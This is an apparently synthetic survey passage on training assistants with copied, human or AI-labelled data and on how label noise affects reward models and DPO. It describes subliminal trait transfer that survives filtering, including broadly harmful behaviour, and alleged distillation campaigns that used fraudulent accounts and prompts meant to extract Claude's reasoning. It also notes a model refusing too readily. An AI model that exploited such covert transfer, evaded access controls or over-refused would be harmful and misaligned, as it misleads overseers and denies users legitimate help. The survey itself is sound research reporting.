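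These results seem to contradict Gudibande and colleagues, since training on ShareGPT raised the MMLU score from 42.3 to 49.3. Part of the difference may come from how each group ran the test. Gudibande and colleagues put five sample questions with answers in each prompt, while Wang and colleagues put none, so their base model had to infer the format. That explanation doesn't fit GSM8K, where training on ShareGPT nearly doubled the score even though every prompt contained eight worked examples. Wang and colleagues concluded that copied data can improve a model significantly if it covers a wide enough range of skills.

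The team dropped Dolly from the training data for Tülu 2, citing its poor performance in the earlier experiments (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *Camels in a Changing Climate*). Trained on Dolly alone, LLaMA 13B had scored 30.5 on average, and its score on a set of hard reasoning tasks had fallen from 39.3 to 28.4. Those results don't show what Dolly contributed to a mixture, where other datasets might have made up for its weaknesses. The team kept human-written data from parts of FLAN and Open Assistant, added LIMA's examples, and wrote 140 demonstrations by hand, but models had written the answers in about two-thirds of the new mixture. The new mixture improved the average score by 13% at 7 billion parameters and by only 1% at 70 billion, so the choice of demonstrations seems to matter less when the base model is stronger.

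### Facts the model does not know

Answers from an expert or a stronger model often contain facts that the base model never learned. Suppose a demonstration correctly names the birthplace of an obscure novelist about whom the model learned nothing in pretraining. SFT makes the model more likely to name that town, but gives it no practice in retrieval because it has no stored fact to retrieve. The model may instead learn a general habit of naming a specific town whether or not it has any basis for one. Gudibande and colleagues mention this danger, crediting John Schulman of OpenAI and others with the idea, but they did not test it.

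Gekhman and colleagues did so in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They turned facts from Wikidata, a public database, into short questions and put each one to a PaLM 2 base model from Google many times, with different sample questions in the prompt. They then sorted the facts by how reliably the model answered:

- **Highly known:** the model's most probable answer was always right.
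- **Maybe known:** the most probable answer was right with some prompts and wrong with others.
- **Weakly known:** the most probable answer was never right, but random sampling sometimes produced the right one.
- **Unknown:** the model never produced the right answer.

The researchers built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and tested each trained model on questions outside its training set. The models learned unknown facts more slowly than known ones. As they learned the unknown facts, they answered more questions wrongly, including some about facts they had known before training. In a linear fit to the results, learning a given share of unknown examples lowered accuracy by roughly as much as learning the same share of known examples raised it.

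Most of the damage came late in training. When the researchers stopped training at the point where the model performed best on held-out questions, it had learned few of the unknown facts, and the examples containing them had done little harm. Removing those examples protected the model even during longer training, and replacing their answers with "I don't know" also reduced the harm. The model did better with "maybe known" facts than with only highly known ones, possibly because it got practice in retrieving things it could recall only some of the time.

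The experiment used one model and very short answers, so the size of the effect may be different for a long answer that mixes familiar and unfamiliar claims. An unfamiliar fact has the same effect in training whether a doctor or GPT-4 wrote the answer. But a fact that is unfamiliar to a small base model may be familiar to a large one. A more knowledgeable author is therefore riskier for a weaker student model, unless the developer checks which facts are already familiar to the student.

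### Refusals, names and hidden traits

A student can also learn from its teacher which requests to refuse. Gudibande and colleagues found that their models became less toxic with more imitation data because they learned to decline the kinds of request that ChatGPT declined. Wang and colleagues found that some students were even less toxic than their teachers. In a test that prompts a model to produce hateful text about particular groups, ChatGPT did so 27.7% of the time and GPT-4 10.6%, compared with 0.1% for the 13-billion-parameter Tülu. The researchers suspect that Tülu had learned to refuse too readily and turned down anything even moderately offensive. Their larger models also hedged more often on a test of truthfulness, which canceled out the benefit of knowing more facts.

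Answers copied from another model can teach a model the wrong name for itself. For Tülu 2, Ivison and colleagues removed examples that mentioned other systems, such as GPT-4 or Claude, because they would have contradicted the hand-written answers about Tülu 2's name and developers.

A developer can find refusals and names by reading the data, but some traits pass through data that appears unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues instructed a version of GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from about 12% before fine-tuning. The researchers also fine-tuned a model on insecure code, which made its behavior broadly harmful. Fresh copies of the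 original model trained on the harmful model's number lists gave harmful answers to ordinary questions far more often than control copies did.

The transfer mostly failed when the teacher and student came from different base models. The exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which the researchers say share the same starting parameters. This suggests that the signal isn't a hidden meaning in the numbers, which any capable model might pick up. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why a shared starting point matters, and a simplified version is short. Let the student start with parameters $\theta_0$ and the teacher have parameters $\theta_0 + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the small change that gave it the trait. On a given input, the two models' outputs differ by about $J\delta$, where $J$ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. One training step that reduces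 the squared difference between the outputs moves the student in the direction $J^{\top}J\delta$. The overlap between that movement and the teacher's own change is

$$\delta^{\top}\left(J^{\top}J\,\delta\right) = \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the input. The argument fails when the student starts from different parameters, because the same $\delta$ has no particular meaning there. The theorem covers only one small step, and fine-tuning involves many, so the evidence for large effects comes from the experiments.

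Human-written answers can't carry a trait in this way, because a person has no parameters in common with the student. Teacher and student do have parameters in common when a developer makes several specialist models from one base and distills them into a single assistant. If one specialist has picked up a fault, filtering its answers for visible signs of that fault may not keep it out of the assistant.

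### On-policy distillation

In the experiments so far, the student trains on text that the teacher has already written. In use, the student has to continue its own text, including its own mistakes, and the teacher's answers contain few examples of how to recover from those. On-policy distillation changes who writes. The student answers the prompt, and the teacher then computes how probable each of the student's tokens would have been in its own answer. Training lowers the quantity

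$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_S}\left[\sum_t \log \pi_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right],$$

where $\pi_S$ is the student, $\pi_T$ the teacher, and $y_{<t}$ the tokens written so far. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, that token adds ln 10, or 2.3, and training will make it less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.6, the token contributes −0.18. The student gets a correction at every token, on text that is by construction close to its own distribution.

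Agarwal and colleagues set out a general form of the method for language models in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2024), and large developers have since adopted it. According to the technical report on Alibaba's Qwen3 models (2025), on-policy distillation gave a small model better mathematics scores than reinforcement learning did, in about a tenth of the computing time.

The method can also repair side effects of other training. In *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, trained a Qwen3 model on internal company documents mixed with some general chat data. The model learned facts from the documents, but its score on an instruction-following test fell from 85% to 79%. The researchers then used the model from before this training as the teacher, rather than a stronger model, and the score recovered to 83% with no loss of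 the new knowledge.

On-policy distillation needs the teacher's token probabilities, which companies often don't give customers. It is also simplest when the teacher and student split text into the same tokens. A developer who wants to copy a competitor's model therefore usually has to train on its finished answers or use it to grade the student's answers.

### The dispute over copies of Claude

Copying from competitors became a political issue in 2026. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its model through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic describes distillation itself as legitimate and widely used, but objects to companies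 breaking its terms of service and regional restrictions to do it.

The allegations grew during the year. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers activity up to August. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) cites that report for totals of over 151 million exchanges for Alibaba and over 23 million for Moonshot from May to July, and over 12.1 million for DeepSeek in 14 days of July. The periods differ and partly overlap, so the figures can't be added or used to rank the companies.

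Anthropic said that Alibaba attached a fixed instruction to each request to make Claude reveal its reasoning, then used the results for supervised fine-tuning of Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 (Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto*, 2026). According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude as a reward model by having it grade answers against written criteria. Anthropic also alleged that SenseTime's training data included Claude transcripts from outside vendors (The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*). If that is correct, a company can acquire answers from a competitor's model without querying it, and records of who bought access won't show all of the copying.

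The companies have said little. When Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, published Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026), Alibaba had not responded to its request. Tian Feng, the expert in that article, called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" behind a leading company. He once headed a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later. According to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*, Moonshot declined to comment after the September report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to a request made outside business hours. China's Commerce Ministry said there was "no factual or legal basis" for accusations of industrial-scale distillation.

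Anthropic says it identified the three companies in its February account from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation by industry partners. In September, three US security agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek. When US officials claimed in July that Moonshot had built its Kimi K3 model through distillation, several outside researchers pointed to a lack of evidence, and some highlighted the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with these companies and supports the export controls that it says distillation undermines.

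Even if every count is accurate, the number of exchanges does not measure how much the copied data improved a model. Measuring that would require retraining Qwen or Kimi without that data. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the benefits of distillation as "very jagged", with large gains in areas where a lab lacks its own training pipeline. This fits the older experiments, in which 6,000 narrow examples helped more on a factual test than a much larger collection of general chat. Anthropic says the February campaigns also concentrated on particular skills, such as coding and using software tools.

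Anthropic warns that models made this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The student models in the studies by Gudibande and colleagues and Wang and colleagues did copy their teachers' refusals, but their training data was general conversation, including some requests that ChatGPT declined. A dataset of only coding tasks would contain few refusals to copy. And because Qwen and Claude come from different base models, the results of Cloud and colleagues give little reason to expect Qwen to pick up Claude's caution from the code alone.

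## Does it matter whether experts, crowd workers or an AI judge the answers?

AI models can also judge answers, and Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that labels from an AI judge cost less than a tenth as much as labels from people. Yet OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to label data in 2025, as Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *HelpSteer3-Preference*.

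The case for hiring experts is that they judge answers more accurately than AI judges or crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, and that an assistant trained on experts' labels behaves better. Researchers can check accuracy by comparing labels, but to test the effect on behavior, they have to train a separate model on each judge's labels for the same answers. Lee and colleagues did this with labels from people and from an AI judge. Several later studies trained only reward models, and the most direct comparison of experts with crowd workers involved no training.

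### Experts and crowd workers on the same answers

*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda et al., 2024) introduced the MultiPref dataset, which contains 10,461 pairs of answers to 5,323 prompts. Two experts with graduate degrees in the relevant field and two ordinary crowd workers judged each pair, according to *ResponseRank* (2025).

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared experts' labels with crowd workers' labels. The two experts who judged a pair disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers also agreed with each other. The groups still gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs and chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

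MultiPref has no independent record of which answer was better, so these figures don't show that the experts were right. Expertise may not even be the cause of the disagreement. If every annotator picked the more popular answer with a probability of 0.82, and there were no ties, two pairs of annotators would both be unanimous about half the time, and in about 9% of those cases they would choose opposite winners. Jha also examined MT-Bench, a test of chat models, where the test's developers and a group of recruited experts chose opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparable items. These two groups of specialists thus disagreed about as often as MultiPref's experts and crowd workers did.

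When Jha ranked the six models in MultiPref by win rate, expert and crowd labels gave the same order. Jha warns that this was partly luck, since at least one model changed places in 28% of random resamples, and estimates an 86% chance of such a change when ranking ten models. A reward model learns from individual labels, so changing annotators could affect it even when the ranking stays the same, but Jha did not train one.

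Three open models used as judges agreed with the crowd workers' labels 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the experts'. Jha suggests, without testing it, that the models may have learned crowd workers' preferences in post-training. The judges also reversed their choice on 24% to 45% of pairs when Jha swapped the order of the answers. The choice of AI judge matters too, as *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that three of four AI judges were biased towards longer answers and the fourth was not.

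Miranda and colleagues compared people with an AI judge, rather than experts with crowd workers, by training reward models on different mixtures of human and AI labels. They then trained another model to predict a reward model's performance from its mixture of labels. A program called a router used these predictions to select which pairs of answers people would label. Reward models trained on the resulting mixtures scored 7% to 13% higher on RewardBench than those trained on only human or only AI labels. RewardBench measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score.

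The researchers designed the router to raise that score, so a second test is more informative. They used the reward models to pick the best of several answers from an assistant, and the mixtures improved results by 2% to 3%. Prompts of moderate complexity or with moderate safety concerns benefited most from human labels. This suggests that a developer can get most of the value of human judgment without paying for it on every pair, though the test involved choosing among finished answers, not training an assistant.

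### NVIDIA's selection of annotators and labels

A developer who hires people still has to decide which of their labels to keep. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes how the chipmaker NVIDIA did this with about 1,000 US annotators from Scale AI. The annotators rated answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness and three other qualities. They lacked programming expertise, so the researchers removed prompts that contained code. At least three people rated each answer, and two more rated it if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness.

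The researchers measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}.$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of answers that received a rating of $i$ from one annotator and $j$ from another, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. A four-point disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement.

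For helpfulness, kappa began at 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after the team clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable annotators and kept only the three closest ratings for each answer. It reached 0.791 after they dropped the answers on which people still differed widely. They discarded about half of the annotations. Part of the rise is automatic, because removing ratings that disagree always raises agreement. The filter can also remove prompts on which careful people disagree because their tastes differ.

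NVIDIA then trained Llama 3 70B as a reward model on each of several datasets. On RewardBench, it scored 88.8% with HelpSteer2, 79.1% with the volunteers' Open Assistant data, 73.9% with a dataset Anthropic released in 2022, and 66.1% with the original HelpSteer, which had one annotator per answer. HelpSteer2 also used different prompts and took its answers from stronger models, so the improvement can't be credited to its labels alone.

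For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA recruited over 6,400 specialist annotators from 77 countries and regions. Three to five annotators again judged each pair, and the researchers kept the three judgments that agreed most. They trained a separate reward model on each of the dataset's four parts. The table shows how accurately these models judged code on two tests, RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

| Part of HelpSteer3 | Requirement for annotators | Pairs | Code, RM-Bench | Code, JudgeBench |
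|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | None beyond the usual screening | 18,638 | 63.1 | 59.5 |
| Science and engineering | Relevant degree | 4,918 | 68.5 | 66.7 |
| Code | Work experience in software | 8,857 | 65.5 | 54.8 |
| Multilingual | Fluency in the language | 8,063 | 66.8 | 59.5 |

Training on labels from software engineers did not produce the best reward model for judging code. The difference between 54.8% and 59.5% on JudgeBench is only two of its 42 coding questions, but the engineers' labels did not lead on RM-Bench either. Wang and colleagues suggest that the guidelines were responsible, because NVIDIA asked the engineers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while both tests reward only correct code. If so, the reward model learned to value comments and style, which the tests do not reward. NVIDIA did not have non-experts label the same pairs, so the experiment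 does not isolate the effect of expertise.

The HelpSteer3 results also show why a reward model's test score is a poor substitute for testing the assistant trained with it. The multilingual reward model scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, compared with 79.9% for one trained on the three English parts. But when NVIDIA used each for RLHF on Llama 3.3 70B, the English reward model raised the assistant's Arena Hard score from 62.4 to 87.0, while the multilingual one raised it only to 69.8.

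Answer length is a likely reason. When the wrong answer was the longer one, the English model's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 59.8%, while the multilingual model's fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. The AI judge that scored Arena Hard may have shared the English model's bias toward long answers. The two assistants' training prompts also differed.

### A small human-checked set that guides AI judges

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) first trained the same kind of reward model on each of dozens of existing public preference datasets and averaged each model's scores on seven tests. The human-labeled datasets HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 gave 63.6 and 68.2, while UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 had labeled, gave 68.8. Human labels had no obvious advantage, though the datasets also differ in size and content. Combining all the datasets gave only 68.9, so adding more data of the same kind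 was not enough to improve the score much.

The researchers, at the Chinese company Skywork AI, then built a dataset in which people checked a small part and AI judges labeled the rest. Each round had four steps:

1. Annotators checked pairs of answers and recorded which answer was better.
2. AI judges labeled a larger set, with similar human-checked pairs in their prompts as examples.
3. The researchers trained a reward model on the AI labels and tested it on the human-checked pairs.
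4. They searched for new pairs resembling those the reward model had got wrong or was unsure about.

For each human-checked pair, the search retrieved up to eight similar ones. It retrieved all eight if the reward model had chosen the wrong answer, but only one if the model had given the right answer a probability of 0.9. After eight rounds, an automatic stage extended the dataset to 26 million pairs. Fewer than 20 trained annotators together made 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months. Their total of roughly 100,000 annotations is less than half a percent of the final number of pairs.

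Liu and colleagues tested how much the human step helped. In the first round, adding pairs that AI judges had filtered raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, while adding pairs that people had filtered raised it by 2.3. Over all eight rounds, the reward model reached 79.0 when human-checked examples guided the filtering and 74.2 when AI judges and a reward model filtered the same pairs without those examples. When the researchers also reversed the labels that seemed wrong and kept those pairs, the scores were 83.0 with the human-checked examples and 74.5 without them.

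The "human" labels, however, involved a lot of help from AI. Another ablation gave the annotators different amounts of assistance.

| What the annotators had | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| No added labels (starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| Also an AI-written description of the task and how to judge it | 72.1 |
| Also search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

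The annotators used a different subset of the data for each condition. Reward models trained on these subsets differed by up to 0.6 points even before the labeling, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided judgments could be chance. The full procedure, in which people checked facts and made the final decision, was much more effective. Liu and colleagues say that AI judges were more reliable than their annotators on mathematics and code, because the annotators were not experts in every topic. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) similarly concludes that existing reward models often outperform non-expert annotators, and that only the best human labels can improve them further.

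Assistants trained with the new reward model also did better. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 40.9 on four chat tests when trained with it, and 34.4 when trained the same way with Skywork's best earlier reward model. This gain reflects the whole dataset, and Liu and colleagues did not measure the human step's share of it by training assistants with and without that step.

### Training assistants on human or AI feedback

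Lee and colleagues ran the more direct experiment in 2023, with models that are now several generations old. They took existing datasets in which people had judged pairs of answers, and had Google's PaLM 2 Large judge the same pairs. For summaries and two kinds of dialogue, they trained one reward model on the human labels and one on the AI labels. They used each reward model to train a much smaller version of PaLM 2 with reinforcement learning, then asked people to judge the trained models' answers.

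People preferred summaries from the model trained on human labels to those from the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model 73% of the time, compared with 71% for the model trained on AI labels. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 64% and 63%. When people compared the two models directly, they preferred the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on dialogue, so neither source of labels had a clear advantage. On prompts that tested safety, people rated 88% of the AI-label model's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the human-label model and 64% for the SFT model. That rating doesn't count needless refusals against a model, so a higher score does not necessarily mean a better assistant. Training on both kinds of labels brought no improvement over human labels alone.

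The human labels in this experiment did not come from specialists. For dialogue, Lee and colleagues used Anthropic's 2022 dataset. Coyne points out that Anthropic chose its annotators mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations and, unlike OpenAI with InstructGPT, did not filter them by agreement. The experiment therefore shows that an AI judge could replace crowd workers on fairly simple tasks, but not that it could replace a doctor who checks a treatment plan.

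For harder tasks, experts increasingly write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer, and an AI judge applies them. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), models trained with human-written rubrics did better than models trained on an AI judge's unaided scores on every benchmark, and better than models trained with AI-written rubrics on 7 of 9 measures. The best results came from adding criteria that a model drew from comparing answers during training. Some of the tests also used human-written rubrics for grading, which may have favored the models trained with them. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that expert effort improves a trained model.

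### Tests in medicine and law

In medicine, much of this work uses HealthBench, an OpenAI test with rubrics written by doctors. *RubricRAG* (2026) asked a Qwen3 model to write rubrics for HealthBench questions without examples, and they shared little wording with the human rubrics. They became more similar when the prompt included human rubrics for related questions. A rubric can differ in wording and still be medically sound, so a more useful test is to train a model on it. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) trained a small Qwen model on AI-written medical rubrics, and it scored 4.5% higher on HealthBench than a model trained on rubrics from a competing automatic method. Both sets of rubrics were generated automatically, so the comparison doesn't show how a model trained on experts' rubrics would have done.

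The evidence from law is mixed. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (2025) had an AI judge and professional lawyers assess four models on the same 50 questions. The AI judge ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash first, while the lawyers preferred GPT-4.1 mini, by 4.25 points to 3.96. Both ranked Llama 3 70B last, so an AI judge may identify a clearly weak model and still disagree with lawyers about the best one. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a human-verified test of legal judgments, found that strong general-purpose models were the most robust judges, and that training reward models on legal preferences brought limited and inconsistent gains.

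People and AI judges can also agree on which model is better but differ on how often it wins. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the majority vote of four AI judges favored a trained model over its starting version on 63.3% of prompts, with 23.3% ties. Non-expert annotators favored it on 50.7%, with about 41% ties. If researchers report only the AI judges' win rate, a change that many people would barely notice can look larger than it is.

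### Annotators' backgrounds and a model's opinions

Many prompts have no correct answer for an expert to identify, so the judgment depends on the annotator's values. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues gave nine models about 1,500 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys and compared their answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. The base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. Models tuned with human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal, wealthier, well-educated and non-religious people.

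The annotators are one possible cause. Of the 19 InstructGPT annotators who answered a survey, about three-quarters were under 35 and nearly nine in ten had a college degree. But the guidelines and demonstrations could have had the same effect. To separate these causes, researchers would need to retrain a model with the same prompts and guidelines but different annotators.

PRISM, a dataset Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, links the backgrounds and stated values of 1,500 participants from 75 countries to their conversations with 21 models. The models' rankings change with the participants included, which helps show how much the choice of people could matter. However, as Jha notes, only one participant rated each conversation, so differences between groups reflect both people's tastes and the topics they chose to discuss.

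A more varied group of annotators may not be enough if the answers they compare are too similar. For the Community Alignment dataset (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied far more than the answers of 21 leading models. If both answers to a question about family duty take the same individualist view, someone who disagrees can't show it by choosing between them. The researchers therefore prompted a model to write deliberately different answers, and found that training on these sets captured varied preferences better. They used this approach to collect almost 200,000 comparisons.

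### Crowd workers who use AI

Crowd workers can also pass the task to a model. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky and colleagues asked 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarize abstracts of medical papers. The researchers estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on their keystrokes and a classifier trained to recognize ChatGPT's summaries. In a follow-up study, the share was about 30%, and it fell by roughly half when the researchers asked workers not to use AI and made copying and pasting harder.

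A newer study suggests the practice has continued. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) found that about 34% of participants from Prolific, another online platform, said they had used AI to help answer open-ended survey questions. Some participants may not have admitted it, and writing survey answers is a different task from judging a chatbot's answers.

Human data is therefore less distinct from AI data than its name suggests. NVIDIA prohibited HelpSteer3's annotators from using AI tools, while Skywork encouraged its annotators to use them under strict rules, yet both companies describe their labels as human. Hidden AI use may be harder to detect in preference data than in written summaries, because a choice between two answers leaves almost no text to examine.

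## How much harm do wrong labels do?

Annotators and AI judges disagree so often that any large preference dataset probably contains some wrong labels. To measure the harm wrong labels do, researchers swap the preferred and rejected answers in some of a dataset's pairs, train a model on the result, and compare it with a model trained on the original labels. In theory, training should still work when a large share of the labels are flipped at random, but in experiments the harm ranges from almost none to a model that writes worse answers than it did before the training.

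### What random flips do to a reward

Let $p$ be the probability that an annotator who makes no mistakes prefers answer A to answer B, and suppose that a share $e$ of the labels then flips at random. A label favors A if the annotator preferred A and the label survived, or if the annotator preferred B and the label flipped:

$$p_{\text{obs}} = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p.$$

If people prefer A to B with probability $p = 0.8$ and each label is flipped with probability $e = 0.2$, the labels favor A 68% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A reward model that fits these labels perfectly therefore learns a gap of 0.75 between A and B instead of the true gap of 1.39.

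Answer A still gets the higher score. As long as $e$ is below one half, $1-2e$ is positive, so the observed preference is above 50% exactly when the true preference is. If half the labels are flipped, they contain no information, and if more than half are flipped, they favor the less preferred answer.

Random flips shrink the gap by the largest proportion for the pairs people agree on most. When 20% of labels are flipped, a pair on which people split 60 to 40 keeps 59% of its gap, while a pair on which they split 99 to 1 keeps only 29%, because its gap falls from 4.60 to 1.35. A reward model would still give a lower score to a dangerous answer that almost everyone dislikes, but by a smaller margin, so some other attractive quality in that answer could more easily make up the difference.

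Flipped labels also increase the amount of data training needs. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) analyzed a version of DPO that corrects for a known flip rate $e$. For a simplified class of models, it showed that this version needs roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs as ordinary DPO needs with clean labels, which is 2.8 times as many at 20% flips and 25 times as many at 40%.

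Nobody knows the flip rate of a real dataset. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a usual range of 20% to 40%. InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every comparison had one right answer and annotators made mistakes independently at the same rate, each would have been wrong about 16% of the time. But annotators with different tastes could also disagree this often without making any mistakes.

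### Why flip experiments disagree

Wang and colleagues randomly flipped labels in HH, Anthropic's 2022 set of helpful dialogues, and TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts. They trained small models with DPO, then used GPT-5 to compare the models' answers with those of the SFT model before DPO. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes a similar experiment on Plasma Plan, a set of step-by-step plans for everyday goals, with win rate measured against plans from a larger model, PaLM 2-L.

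*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) made the flips depend on the content. A randomly chosen rule gave each pair a flip probability based on the answers' lengths, their perplexity and the difference between their scores, and the researchers flipped the pairs with the highest probabilities. They used UltraFeedback and HH_Golden, a variant of HH in which the preferred and rejected answers are much easier to tell apart. Here too, the models competed against their own SFT versions, and the table shows the win rates for ordinary DPO, in percent.

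| Source | Model | Dataset | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | HH | 85.4 | | 80.4 | | 69.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | TL;DR | 72.2 | | 64.6 | | 56.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B | HH | 75.4 | | 68.2 | | 58.2 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B | TL;DR | 73.9 | | 65.4 | | 54.5 |
| *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* | PaLM 2-XS | Plasma Plan | 83.2 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 79.6 | |
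| Xu and colleagues | Pythia 1B | UltraFeedback | 67.0 | 60.1 | 56.4 | 64.7 | 64.4 |
| Xu and colleagues | Pythia 1B | HH_Golden | 87.0 | 34.1 | 30.0 | 21.1 | 26.9 |

A win rate of 50% against the SFT model means DPO made no improvement. Measured from that baseline, flipping 20% of the labels reduced Llama's improvement by 14% on HH and 34% on TL;DR, and flipping 40% reduced it by 44% and 73%. Flipped labels also made reward models worse. When Wang and colleagues used one for reinforcement learning with Qwen3 1.7B on HH, the win rate was 55.0% with the original labels and 48.5% with 40% flipped, so the training no longer helped.

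The Plasma Plan model lost far less, and the source of its labels is a likely reason. PaLM 2-L both labeled the training pairs and judged the test, so by the judge's standard the labels were correct until the researchers flipped some. HH and TL;DR have human labels, which contain errors from the start. If the original error rate is $e_0$ and the new flips are random, the total error rate follows from

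$$1-2e_{\text{total}} = (1-2e_0)(1-2e).$$

If 25% of a dataset's labels are already wrong, flipping 20% of all labels at random raises the total error rate to 35%, and flipping 40% raises it to 45%. A total error rate of $e$ shrinks each preference's distance from an even split to $1-2e$ of its original size. This factor falls from 0.5 to 0.3 with 20% flips and to 0.1 with 40%. In a clean dataset with 30% flips, it is still 0.4.

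The Plasma Plan researchers also compared several saved versions of each model and kept the one the AI judge rated best, which gives some protection against training for too long on wrong labels. Their result has two weaknesses: they trained only once per setting, and both of DPO's published scores at 30% flips are identical to those listed for a different base model, Gemma 7B, with no flips. The match may be a copying error, so the 10% and 20% figures are safer to rely on.

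Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) reported steeper losses in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, finding that raising the noise rate by 10 percentage points could lower the win rate by 30 points. The effect of such an increase depends heavily on the starting noise rate. Going from no errors to 10% removes a fifth of the remaining signal, while going from 35% to 45% removes two-thirds.

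The HH_Golden model lost even more, 53 points with only 10% of pairs flipped. Xu and colleagues flipped pairs by a rule, so similar pairs were flipped together and the model could learn the rule, whereas random errors on similar pairs tend to cancel out. They also say that DPO is especially fragile when preferred and rejected answers come from clearly different distributions. The UltraFeedback row is harder to interpret because its win rate falls and then rises again. The researchers also removed close pairs before adding flips, but kept them in the set without flips.

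How well a model ranked answers was a poor guide to how well it wrote them. With 10% of labels flipped, the HH_Golden model still identified the better of two answers 93.5% of the time, but its own answers had become worse than the SFT model's. With 40% flipped on UltraFeedback, the model ranked answers barely better than chance (51.9%), yet it won 64.4% of its comparisons. DPO's loss depends on the difference between two answers' probabilities and doesn't determine where the rest of the probability goes. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, DPO made both the preferred and the rejected answers less likely. Random flips preserve the order of two answers, but this is therefore only limited evidence that the model will write good ones.

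### Losses that correct for noise

If a developer knows the flip rate, a change to the loss can cancel its average effect. Let $L_A$ be the DPO loss when the label favors A, and $L_B$ the loss when it favors B. For a label that favors A, the method of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, called rDPO, uses

$$\hat{L}_A = \frac{(1-e)\,L_A - e\,L_B}{1-2e}.$$

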